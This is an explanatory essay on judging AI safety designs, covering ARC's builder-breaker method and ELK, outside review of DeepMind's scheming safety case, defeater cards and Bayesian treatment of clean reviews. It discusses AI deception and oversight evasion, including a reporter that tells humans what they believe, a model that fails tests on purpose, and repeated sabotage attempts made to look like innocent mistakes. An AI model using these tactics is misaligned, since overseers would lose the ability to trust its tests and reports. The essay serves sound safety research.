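The main criticism is that nobody can build a good enough world model. For example, to guarantee that an AI never designs a dangerous protein, the model would have to predict what any protein might do in the human body, which biologists can't reliably do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but says such models "remain challenging to construct". Karnofsky's objection to MIRI applies here too. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, so people shouldn't stake everything on a theory they haven't tested by experiment.

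*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this. A world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use, and where possible it should overestimate what might happen. A guarantee about the insulin pump's maximum dose, for example, needs no theory of diabetes. This is a good answer for narrow systems. But for an AI that can act almost anywhere, the model would have to cover almost everything, and overestimating every danger would rule out most useful actions as well.

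Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple originally led. It set out to build mathematical tools, develop specialised AI systems to use them, and apply the results. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would expand the tools instead of investing in specialised systems, because the most capable general AI systems had improved so fast. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency moved the applications towards cybersecurity in 2026. ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to quickly produce formally verified work.

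Proving that the software an AI writes is correct should be easier than guaranteeing how an AI affects the world, since a program is easier to model than a society. But it is a weaker safety guarantee, because an AI that writes provably correct software could still be dangerous in other ways.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying what AI agents plan to do, found that only one approach, runtime monitoring, has demonstrated use in production. Runtime monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, and its guarantees cover only the next step or the next few. In one of the surveyed studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safely completed task.

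The survey also found that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually follow the rules of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of such a specification, so somebody still has to compare the specification with what people wanted.

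## Search for flaws

An assessor still has to look for flaws that the proofs don't cover. It makes sense to start with the search that takes the least work. The designer attacks the design first, because nobody else knows its assumptions as well. Then outsiders attack it, because they have no stake in its success. Finally, a review team checks the written safety argument claim by claim. This comes last because it can take months, which would be wasted on a design that an outsider could break in an afternoon.

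### Presume that the design fails

Assessors should assume that a new design fails until it has survived sustained attempts to break it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim "as though it were false" and ask for stronger evidence as the possible failure gets more severe and harder to reverse.

The reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that approving a flawed design does 1,000 times as much damage as rejecting a sound one. If $p$ is the probability that the design is flawed, approving it is worthwhile only if

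$$1{,}000\,p < 1 - p,$$

which means that $p$ has to be below about 0.1%. Few designs can meet that standard on the day their authors propose them.

The presumption mainly determines who has to do the work. A critic of the research adviser can object that nobody has shown that the checkers recognise harmful answers, without having to produce an answer that would fool them. But the author must be able to overcome the presumption. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general AI system might do, so an assessor who insists on certainty will reject every design, including ones safer than the systems already in use. It helps if the two sides agree beforehand which attacks the design has to survive.

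In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed their own limitations. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers, but the results suggest that alignment researchers look for flaws in their own work much more often than they have outsiders test it.

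### The author attacks first

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which uses a method of self-criticism with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train an AI. The breaker describes a specific situation in which that training would produce a bad result. The builder revises the proposal, the breaker looks for another situation, and so on. One person can play both roles. The situation doesn't have to be likely, but it has to be concrete enough for the builder to check whether it could happen, so "the AI might deceive us" is too vague.

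ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) applied this method to getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks normal, but the predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wants to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

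The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases where people know the answer. The breaker replies that two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor has worked out into plain answers. The other, which ARC calls a human simulator, gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people know the truth, so the training may produce either one. After the theft, the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe. Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imaginary conversation in which an AI that says whatever people are most likely to believe answers "Yes" to this question.

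The builder then adds a penalty for complexity, hoping that a reporter that has to model a person will be more complicated than an honest one. The breaker's answer, summarised in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, is that the predictor's model of the world might be far larger than a person's and organised in a completely different way. An honest reporter would then have to be very complicated to translate it, while a person's model would be simpler to copy, so the penalty would favour the human simulator.

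A penalty for slow reporters fails in a similar situation. If each thing people ask about depends on a large part of the predictor's model, answering honestly takes a lot of computation, while working out what a person would believe may take much less.

These exchanges led ARC to suspect that better training data alone can't solve the problem, and that the training must also depend on the network's internal structure. This is more useful than a list of separate failures because builders can use it to avoid a whole class of proposals. But ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, and it conceded that its counterexamples might never come up in practice, so a proposal that the breaker defeats might still work most of the time.

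### Invite outsiders

In a 2018 post, *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano had already offered outsiders $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to AI safety was doomed. The approach, iterated amplification, starts with a person who answers hard questions by dividing them among copies of an AI assistant. Developers train a faster assistant to imitate the whole group, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the new assistant.

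Christiano listed six ways the proposal might fail and said there were plenty of other possible problems. He was most interested in critics who would describe a problem, explore the natural fixes and show why they would all fail. A commenter asked how anyone could show this for every possible fix. Christiano replied that he expected informal reasoning, rather than a rigorous proof, that "we won't be able to find a way around this problem."

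He gave Wei Dai $5,000 for points about how hard it would be for an AI to learn corrigibility (roughly, willingness to let people correct it) from small pieces of a task. The user William_S received $2,000 for clearly explaining a constraint on the design that would make people less optimistic about it.

The remaining $3,000 went to Eric Langlois, who criticised a planned defence against manipulation in which each assistant would see only a piece of the input too small to corrupt that assistant. Langlois argued that an attacker could still manipulate the system as a whole. Systems made of simple steps can often carry out any computation, given the right input. Attackers exploit this in ordinary software by stringing together fragments of a program's own code to make it do something else. Similarly, a malicious input might get the assistants to carry out an attacker's program together, even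 though none of them had seen anything suspicious. Giving each assistant even less information might make the attack harder to notice. Langlois's criticism is close to what Christiano had asked for, because it explains why an obvious fix could backfire.

None of the winners showed that the approach was doomed. Christiano had said in advance that such a result wouldn't mean the approach was promising, partly because he hadn't explained his ideas clearly enough for critics to attack them easily.

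ARC's contest in early 2022 reversed the roles, with outsiders as builders and ARC as the breaker. A proposal for solving ELK could win $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had published. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal ARC hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or would take a new idea to break.

According to *ELK first round contest winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, divided into 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize. An entry could win a prize even if ARC then broke it with a new counterexample, so winning didn't mean that a proposal worked.

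Publishing the old counterexamples also saved time. One participant wrote in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that he had sent ARC a couple of rough ideas, which ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered.

### Review every claim

Contestants attack whatever interests them, so they may leave parts of an argument unexamined. A structured review is supposed to cover all of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. They tried to show that the model was not safe to use, to counter its developers' bias towards confirming that it was.

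Let $H$ mean that the model causes severe harm, $S$ that it is as good at stealth as the best humans, and $A$ that it has basic situational awareness (it knows enough about itself and its circumstances to make use of the knowledge). The safety case then argues:

$$H \Rightarrow (S \text{ and } A), \qquad \text{not } S \ \text{ or } \ \text{not } A, \qquad \text{therefore not } H.$$

A misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and this model lacks at least one of them. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any flaw must be in the premises or in what the terms mean. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

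The review had seven steps:

1. Learn how safety cases work.
2. Have each member read the case alone and write down doubts.
3. Check what the case covers, which decision it supports and whether its logic holds.
4. Describe the whole system, including its tools, memory, monitors and human overseers.
5. Work out how the system could cause severe harm.
6. Weigh the evidence and look for counterexamples.
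7. Write counter-cases, which are organised arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

To check the argument's logic, two members each reviewed every element of one branch, then criticised each other's work. They recorded each specific reason to doubt a claim or step as a "defeater". The table shows the main ones.

| DeepMind's claim | Defeater | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
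| The model could not cause severe harm | The argument covers only harm through scheming, and "severe" is undefined | Narrow the claim and define the term |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | A user may supply the information the model lacks, or the model may openly persuade staff to relax their oversight | Show that the model lacks both abilities |
| The stealth must match the best humans' | An AI may act too fast for its overseers, get more chances than a person, or write code nobody can follow | Assume that less stealth is enough, or show that oversight of AI is strong |
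| The model lacks situational awareness | Nine of the eleven tests depend on realising that a configuration file needs changing | Use more varied tests |
| Failing the tests shows inability | The model may have failed on purpose, and the tests mostly leave out the tools and memory it would have in use | Check for deliberate failure and test the whole system |

If the second defeater holds, either ability would be enough for severe harm, so DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. The last defeater makes the argument partly circular. A model that recognised the tests could fail them deliberately, so its failures show that it lacks awareness only if we already assume it wasn't aware enough to do this. DeepMind had raised some of these doubts itself, including all of those about stealth, but hadn't explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

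The claim about stealth relies on a comparison with employees. DeepMind said oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers looked for cases where people caused severe harm without that skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the harmful change got past the usual controls without skilful concealment.

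CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But both incidents were accidents, so a defender of the safety case could say that a few harmful changes get through by luck because companies make so many, and that a saboteur couldn't count on that luck.

An AI might be able to, though, if it made enough attempts. Suppose that overseers catch 99.9% of harmful changes and take each one they catch for an honest mistake. A person who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting one through. An AI that makes a thousand has a chance of

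$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The AI only needs to be stealthy enough that its failed attempts look innocent. The overseers would probably become suspicious well before the thousandth attempt, but the safety case would have to show this.

The reviewers concluded that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. According to the three counter-cases, DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model rather than about how the company manages safety.

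The early steps were surprisingly productive. The doubts that members pooled after their first readings already included many of the points they later worked out in detail. When they returned to that list at the end, they found some significant points they had never developed, such as that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Working out the routes to harm took time but helped them understand the system. The two members who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", and the team recommends this step only if there is time. With closer contact with DeepMind, the team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing much of it.

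The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than the one DeepMind meant it to meet.

### Record each doubt and its answer

A review like this produces dozens of doubts, and the team needs a record of why it dropped some of them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for this record, based on a survey of 46 papers. Each card lists which claim the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and what anyone has done about it. It also lists the doubt's status, such as open, mitigated or residual (some of the risk remains).

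In one example, a drone has to avoid other aircraft when its pilot can't see it. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors, and the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card describing this flaw proposes limiting the angle of the optical sensor to keep it away from the sun, but this fix isn't available on every drone, and some risk of missing another aircraft remains.

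The reason for dismissing a doubt is especially important, because the dismissal may depend on an assumption that later changes. A shortened card for the Knight Capital objection might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | Severe harm requires stealth equal to the best humans' |
| Doubt | Knight Capital lost over $460 million through a faulty change that nobody had skilfully concealed |
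| Decision | Dismissed as a counterexample |
| Reason | The loss is below the $1 billion threshold |
| Reopen if | Anyone uses the safety case with a lower threshold |

The fictional robot company with the $10 million limit would have to reopen this objection, but it couldn't know that if the record said only "dismissed".

Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were little more than "Unless it doesn't work." The card requires critics to explain how the failure would happen and what it would affect. But it can't stop a team from filling out cards for trivial doubts and leaving out the serious ones, which the paper calls defeater hacking. The cards also take time to write, and user studies have not yet shown whether they improve reviews.

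### False alarms and demonstrations

Some objections are wrong. They waste the author's time and may lead people to abandon a sound design. Critics can still benefit from raising them, since people soon forget failed predictions.

Suppose a critic gains 1 unit of reputation for reporting a real flaw and loses $c$ for reporting a false one. If the flaw has a probability $p$ of being real, reporting it pays whenever $p > c(1-p)$, which is the same as

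$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If critics face no penalty for false alarms, they gain by reporting every flaw that has any chance of being real. If the penalty for a false alarm is a quarter of the reward for a real discovery, they gain on average only when $p$ is above 20%. A critic who sees a 10% chance of a catastrophic flaw then has a reason to keep quiet, even though an assessor would certainly want to hear about it. It is probably better to let critics raise unlikely flaws freely, as long as they say how likely they think each one is and what would prove them wrong. Christiano's prize avoided part of the problem by paying only for the best few criticisms, so a long list of weak ones earned nothing.

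Another remedy, common in computer security, is to count a flaw only after the critic has demonstrated it. This works well when a demonstration is easy and harmless. The Csmith team could show a compiler's developers a program that the compiler translated wrongly, which left little to dispute. People who favour this standard for AI point out that it is much easier to describe a failure persuasively than to make one happen.

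Nobody can safely demonstrate some of the most important flaws. Fully demonstrating that AIXI would seize its reward button, for example, would require a machine powerful enough to seize it. Navaie argues more generally that researchers can't ethically "test to failure" when the failure could harm a whole civilisation. Other flaws appear only at capability levels that no system has reached, or in designs that nobody has built. If assessors counted only flaws that someone had demonstrated, critics could prove their case only when it was too late.

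But even if this reply is right, critics should still provide some evidence. An argument for a flaw has several steps, and critics can often test some of them safely. The Llama-3.1-8B experiment, for example, tested one step of the argument about AIXI, though the step in which a system seizes control of its reward still depends on reasoning alone. Critics should demonstrate the steps they safely can and describe the others concretely enough for the author to dispute a particular one, as ARC's breaker does.

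An assessor can then sort the objections with three questions:

1. Does the failure follow from the design as written, under its stated conditions? If it doesn't, the objection is mistaken.
2. If it does follow, can the author prevent it, along with other failures that have the same cause, and still have a useful design? If so, the flaw is repairable.
3. Does every natural repair fail for the same reason? If so, the flaw is fatal to the safety claim.

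An objection that nobody can settle yet stays open, and under the presumption of failure it counts against the design.

DeepMind could fix the overly broad claim in its safety case by limiting it to harm through scheming, though other kinds of harm would then need a separate argument. If ARC is right about training data, any plan that relies only on better data will fail because of the human simulator. A repair can also create a new flaw, so the author has to search the revised design for flaws again before anyone approves it.

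Mistaken objections can still be useful. The nuclear-war objection in the Friendly AI Game was probably mistaken, but the design it was aimed at was flawed anyway. Before dismissing an objection, an assessor should check whether a small change would make it correct.

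## Work out what it means when no flaw is found

If the critics finish their search without finding a fatal flaw, the chance that the design is sound depends on how often designs of this kind are sound and how often these critics notice a fatal flaw when there is one.

### What a clean search adds

Let the base rate $p$ be the share of comparable designs that are sound, and let the detection rate $d$ be the probability that the critics find a fatal flaw when there is one. Assume for now that they never report a fatal flaw in a sound design.

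Take 1,000 designs, with $p$ = 5% and $d$ = 90%. Fifty designs are sound, and the critics pass all of them. Of the 950 flawed designs, they catch 855 and miss 95. They therefore pass 145 designs, of which 50 are sound, so a design that passes has a 34% chance of being sound. The general formula is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{no flaw found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

The numerator is the share of all designs that are sound and pass. The denominator adds the flawed ones that the critics miss.

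| Base rate $p$ | $d$ = 50% | $d$ = 90% | $d$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

When most proposals fail and the critics are mediocre, finding no flaw means little. If 5% of designs are sound and critics catch half of all fatal flaws, a design they pass has only about a 10% chance of being sound. Even if they catch nine in ten, about two-thirds of the designs they pass have a fatal flaw.

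A clean search multiplies the odds that a design is sound by $1/(1-d)$, which is 2 for a 50% detection rate, 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%. An assessor who wants the chance of a flaw below 0.1%, the limit set by treating a wrong approval as 1,000 times worse than a wrong rejection, needs odds of 999 to 1. If the base rate of sound designs is 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the search would have to multiply them by about 19,000, which takes a detection rate above 99.99%. It is hard to believe that any critic is that reliable, so the assessor needs other evidence that the design is sound.

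Real critics sometimes condemn sound designs. If they do this with probability $f$, a clean search multiplies the odds by $(1-f)/(1-d)$ instead. With $f$ = 30%, the 34% in the example falls to 27%. If a critic condemns 90% of designs whether or not they are sound, a pass from that critic is no evidence that a design is sound.

The formula also assumes that the design is typical of its group. An author breaks this assumption if he keeps revising until the critics have no objections left, because he may remove only the flaws they can see.

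### Where the base rate could come from

Nobody has a good figure for $p$ for most AI designs, but ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge gives a rough one for a single hard problem. None of its 197 proposals won the top prize. If 1.5% of such proposals were good enough, the chance of no winner among 197 would be only about 5%, so $p$ is probably lower than 1.5%, assuming ARC would have recognised a winner. But ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, and more modest proposals should succeed more often.

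Cryptographers have a longer record. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in December 2016 to find encryption and signature methods that quantum computers couldn't break. NIST accepted 69 submissions for the first round.

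By 2023, researchers had broken about half of the 69 submissions, according to a count by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had submitted designs himself. They had broken a quarter of the submissions that were still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019, and more than a third of the submissions NIST chose for the second round. Bernstein counted a submission as broken if its smallest version fell short of the minimum security NIST had asked for, so some of these breaks had little practical effect.

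We can use the first two figures to check the formula. If half the submissions were sound and researchers found two-thirds of the flawed ones during the first round, the formula gives 75% of the survivors as sound, which matches Bernstein's count. Both inputs are optimistic, because researchers may yet break more of the submissions.

The third figure is odd, since NIST's experts should have picked better schemes than the average survivor. Perhaps researchers kept attacking the schemes NIST chose and lost interest in the others. In that case, the rejected schemes probably contain flaws that nobody has looked for, and a quarter is too low.

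One submission, SIKE, lasted until the fourth round. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed its underlying method in 2011. Two people who want to share a secret key each take a secret walk through an enormous network of elliptic curves (mathematical objects used in much of today's encryption). Each publishes the curve where their walk ended, along with some extra information that the other person needs. An eavesdropper was supposed to have no practical way to work out either walk from what was published.

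NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru revealed that they had broken it. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), their attack took 62 minutes on the weakest version and just under a day on the strongest. Other researchers soon cut the 62 minutes to ten.

Castryck and Decru combined the extra information with a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before Jao and De Feo proposed their method. Once they found the theorem, they worked out the attack in a day or two. Decru had been trying to extend the method, and when that failed he realised that his approach might work as an attack. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop this branch of cryptography and had worked on the more complicated objects used in the attack, told Quanta Magazine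 "shame on me" for not thinking of it.

So at least one expert had known much of the relevant mathematics and missed the attack. The eleven years of failed attacks on SIKE that an assessor could have cited in June 2022 were weaker evidence than they looked, because nobody had tried this approach. Estimating $d$, and how much each further critic adds to it, therefore requires more than a count of years or attackers.

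### Is cryptography a fair comparison?

Critics of cryptographic schemes have some advantages over critics of AI designs. Cryptographers largely agree on what counts as a break. Castryck and Decru could demonstrate theirs on a laptop without hurting anyone, and Jao could check it. Critics of an AI design often have no agreed definition of failure, and some of the worst flaws would appear only in machines that nobody has built. This suggests that $d$ is lower for AI, so a search that finds no flaw should be weaker evidence that the design is sound.

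The base rate for AI designs could be higher or lower than in cryptography. NIST's submitters were specialists aiming at a precise target, in a field with long experience of failure. People who propose ways to keep a superhuman AI safe lack both that target and that experience, so a base rate of 50% is probably generous for their proposals. But cryptographers make a very demanding claim, that every practical attack will fail, and many AI safety claims are much easier to meet. For example, nearly every claim that a particular customer-service chatbot won't cause a catastrophe is true, because the chatbot can't do much. An assessor should therefore take $p$ from designs that made a similar claim, even if they used different technology.

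People who expect training to convey what developers mean, as Pope does, will choose a higher $p$ than people who share Yudkowsky's view. Suppose someone in the first group starts at 50% and someone in the second at 1%, and both accept that a review which found no flaw had a 90% chance of catching one if it existed. The first is then 91% confident that the design is sound, and the second is 9% confident. They could agree about everything the critics did and still disagree about whether to approve the design. Reporting the result for several values of $p$ is therefore more honest than picking one.

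### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some safety arguments end with a number, such as a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of failure if the argument is right. Let $r$ be the figure the argument arrives at, $q$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $h$ the chance of failure if it is. Then

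$$P(\text{failure}) = (1-q)\,r + q\,h.$$

The author's calculation supplies only $r$.

Suppose that 90% of arguments like this one are sound, and that critics with a 90% detection rate have found nothing wrong with it. By the earlier formula, it still has about a 1% chance of being flawed. If the failure is 10% likely when the argument is flawed, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx 0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001.$$

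The real figure is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the author's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more careful calculation would hardly lower it, just as a better proof hardly lowered the limit for guaranteed safe AI. Only better evidence that the argument is sound, or that a flaw in it would do little harm, can lower the total much.

The 1% in this example is not especially gloomy. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions, since a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing. They divide such flaws into three kinds, and an assessor can look for each of them in an AI safety argument:

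| What fails | A case from the paper | What to ask about an AI design |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it | Do we understand how training shapes a network's aims? |
| Model | A 1954 nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers left out a reaction involving lithium-7 | Does the argument include the tools and users the system will have? |
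| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two teams' software used different units | Has someone else repeated the calculation? |

Their main example is the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One worry was that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

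The argument did have a flaw, which physicists noticed only after RHIC had been running for five years. Similar collisions happen naturally in space, and the safety report had relied on the survival of the Earth, the Moon and the stars to show that they are harmless. But anyone making this argument must live on a planet that survived, even if most planets didn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The accelerator was probably safe even though the argument was flawed, so the chance of failure under a flawed argument, $h$, needs its own estimate.

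Doubt about an argument nearly always raises the estimate of a risk when that estimate is very low. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it can be higher by far more. For middling estimates, a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the risk as understated it.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any mechanism by which it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to the pencil. An AI developer can't always give the same reply, because critics have described mechanisms by which a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.

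A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can greatly reduce the risk. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it wouldn't create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and all three would have to fail for there to be a danger. Several theories imply that such a black hole would vanish almost at once. If it didn't vanish, it would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would then already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If it neither vanished nor kept its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

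If three arguments each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But arguments are seldom fully independent. A developer might argue that an AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe and that its monitors would stop it if it tried. An AI that hid its abilities during testing could make both arguments fail.

Even when several arguments support it, an extremely small probability deserves suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. The physics may imply such a figure, but nobody can be that sure they have the physics right.

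### How much confidence is enough

Safety engineers usually demand stronger evidence when a failure would do more harm. Civil aviation allows a fault that would make the crew's work much harder to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but one that would destroy the aircraft must be rarer than about once in a billion. Software whose failure could cause a crash also has to pass more checks, some of them by people who didn't write it. Besides calculations, aviation authorities have evidence from the tens of millions of hours that airliners fly each year and from accident investigations.

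Ord and colleagues apply the same principle to the LHC. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the sake of the research. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster must stay below about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed can be at most about 0.15%. They didn't think anyone had justified a figure that low, and wanted further analysis before CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, relied on its safety report.

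Soares and Yudkowsky seem to set a far lower standard for a very powerful AI than airlines have to meet. Soares asks developers why they are at least 50% confident that their AI will do what they need, and says that demanding a proof would be crazy. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

They take the risk seriously. They think that if careful developers don't act, somebody else will soon build an AI that kills everyone, so they want the careful developers to use their own AI for what they call a pivotal act, a single step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building such an AI.

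The disagreement is largely about what happens if nobody launches the AI. Let $s$ be the chance that launching it goes well, and $w$ the chance of an equally bad catastrophe if its developers don't launch. If these are the only two options, launching is the safer one when

$$1 - s < w.$$

If $w$ is 1%, $s$ has to be above 99%, and developers should be as careful as aircraft engineers. If $w$ is 90%, $s$ only has to be above 10%. Because the required $s$ depends on $w$, an assessor who is told that a 50% chance is good enough should ask for the evidence about $w$. Developers who want to launch have a motive to overestimate how dangerous their rivals are.

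They may also be able to wait. Suppose another year of work would raise $s$ from 50% to 90%, with a 5% chance that a rival causes a catastrophe in the meantime. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, so waiting is much better than launching now, even if never launching would be disastrous.

Even 50% confidence is hard to reach by searching for flaws. At a base rate of 5%, the critics would need a detection rate of about 95%, and at 1%, about 99%. Soares considers three other ways a developer might become confident: checking the AI's plan, understanding its thinking, or having seen it succeed at many similar tasks. He expects all three to fail for a pivotal act. People couldn't follow a plan that complicated, they understand very little of what trained networks are thinking, and they couldn't rehearse the act safely, because a capable AI might notice that it was only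 a rehearsal.

### When a mistake can be undone

SIKE's failure did little damage because few people relied on the method yet. Jao, who had lost more than a decade's work, was glad that "at least it got broken now." NIST still had other candidates, and in March 2025 it chose one of them, HQC, to standardise.

Suppose that approving a sound design brings a benefit $B$, that approving a flawed one brings a loss $L$, and that rejecting either leaves things as they are. If $s$ is now the chance that the design is sound, approval is worthwhile on average when

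$$s > \frac{L}{L+B}.$$

If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, $s$ has to be above 99.9%. If the two are equal, 50% is enough. If developers can undo a failure so easily that the loss is only a tenth of the benefit, 10% is enough. The design from the beginning of this section, with its 34% chance of being sound, might therefore be worth a small trial that its operators can stop, but giving it powers that nobody could take back would be reckless.

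A trial also produces evidence that a review on paper can't, but only about flaws that show up at the scale of the trial. With AIXI, the first trial to reveal the flaw might also be the first that its operators couldn't stop. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from situations like this. He thinks people could solve the problem if they had unlimited retries, as scientists usually do, but he expects the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone.

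Others expect AI to improve more gradually, with no single moment at which one system could overpower the world. Developers would then see smaller failures first and could learn from them. How much confidence to demand depends heavily on which view is right. Anyone whose proposal relies on gradual improvement should explain which failures operators would see in time and how they would undo them. If the answer is "We can always switch it off," that claim needs as much scrutiny as any other part of the safety argument.

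## Measure how good the critics are

Bruce Schneier remarks in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can invent a security system he himself cannot break. When someone hands you a system and says it is secure, Schneier advises answering, "Show me what you've broken". An assessor can ask the same of a critic who has found no flaw in a design.

Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, learned this from his own mistake. As a student in the early 1970s, he devised a cipher that he thought even government intelligence agencies couldn't crack. Years later he found the same cipher in several textbooks, including one where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. Yudkowsky thinks amateurs who invent ciphers picture someone who looks at the scrambled text, sees no pattern and gives up, rather than a determined attacker.

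A weak first review can do lasting harm. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no cryptographic training who designed his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day, then broke the client's fixed version in two days. A less skilled reviewer might have passed the first version, and according to Schneier, people seldom look again at a cipher that has survived its first review.

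### What has the critic broken?

Yudkowsky applies Schneier's rule to AI. He would ask anyone who claims to be an expert on AI safety for their record of finding structural flaws in proposed solutions. At least some of those proposals should have been precise enough for the critic to demonstrate the flaw decisively, as Hay could with AIXI's formula. When a proposal is vague, a critic may win the argument only because its author argues badly.

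A critic's record of finding flaws is better evidence of skill than their reputation. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to MIRI's dialogue, Coral says that people who are good at spotting security flaws can tell when others lack the skill, but people without it have trouble telling who has it. She also thinks the skill is separate from general intelligence and programming ability. If she is right, an assessor who chooses critics because they seem clever may end up with people who are bad at finding flaws.

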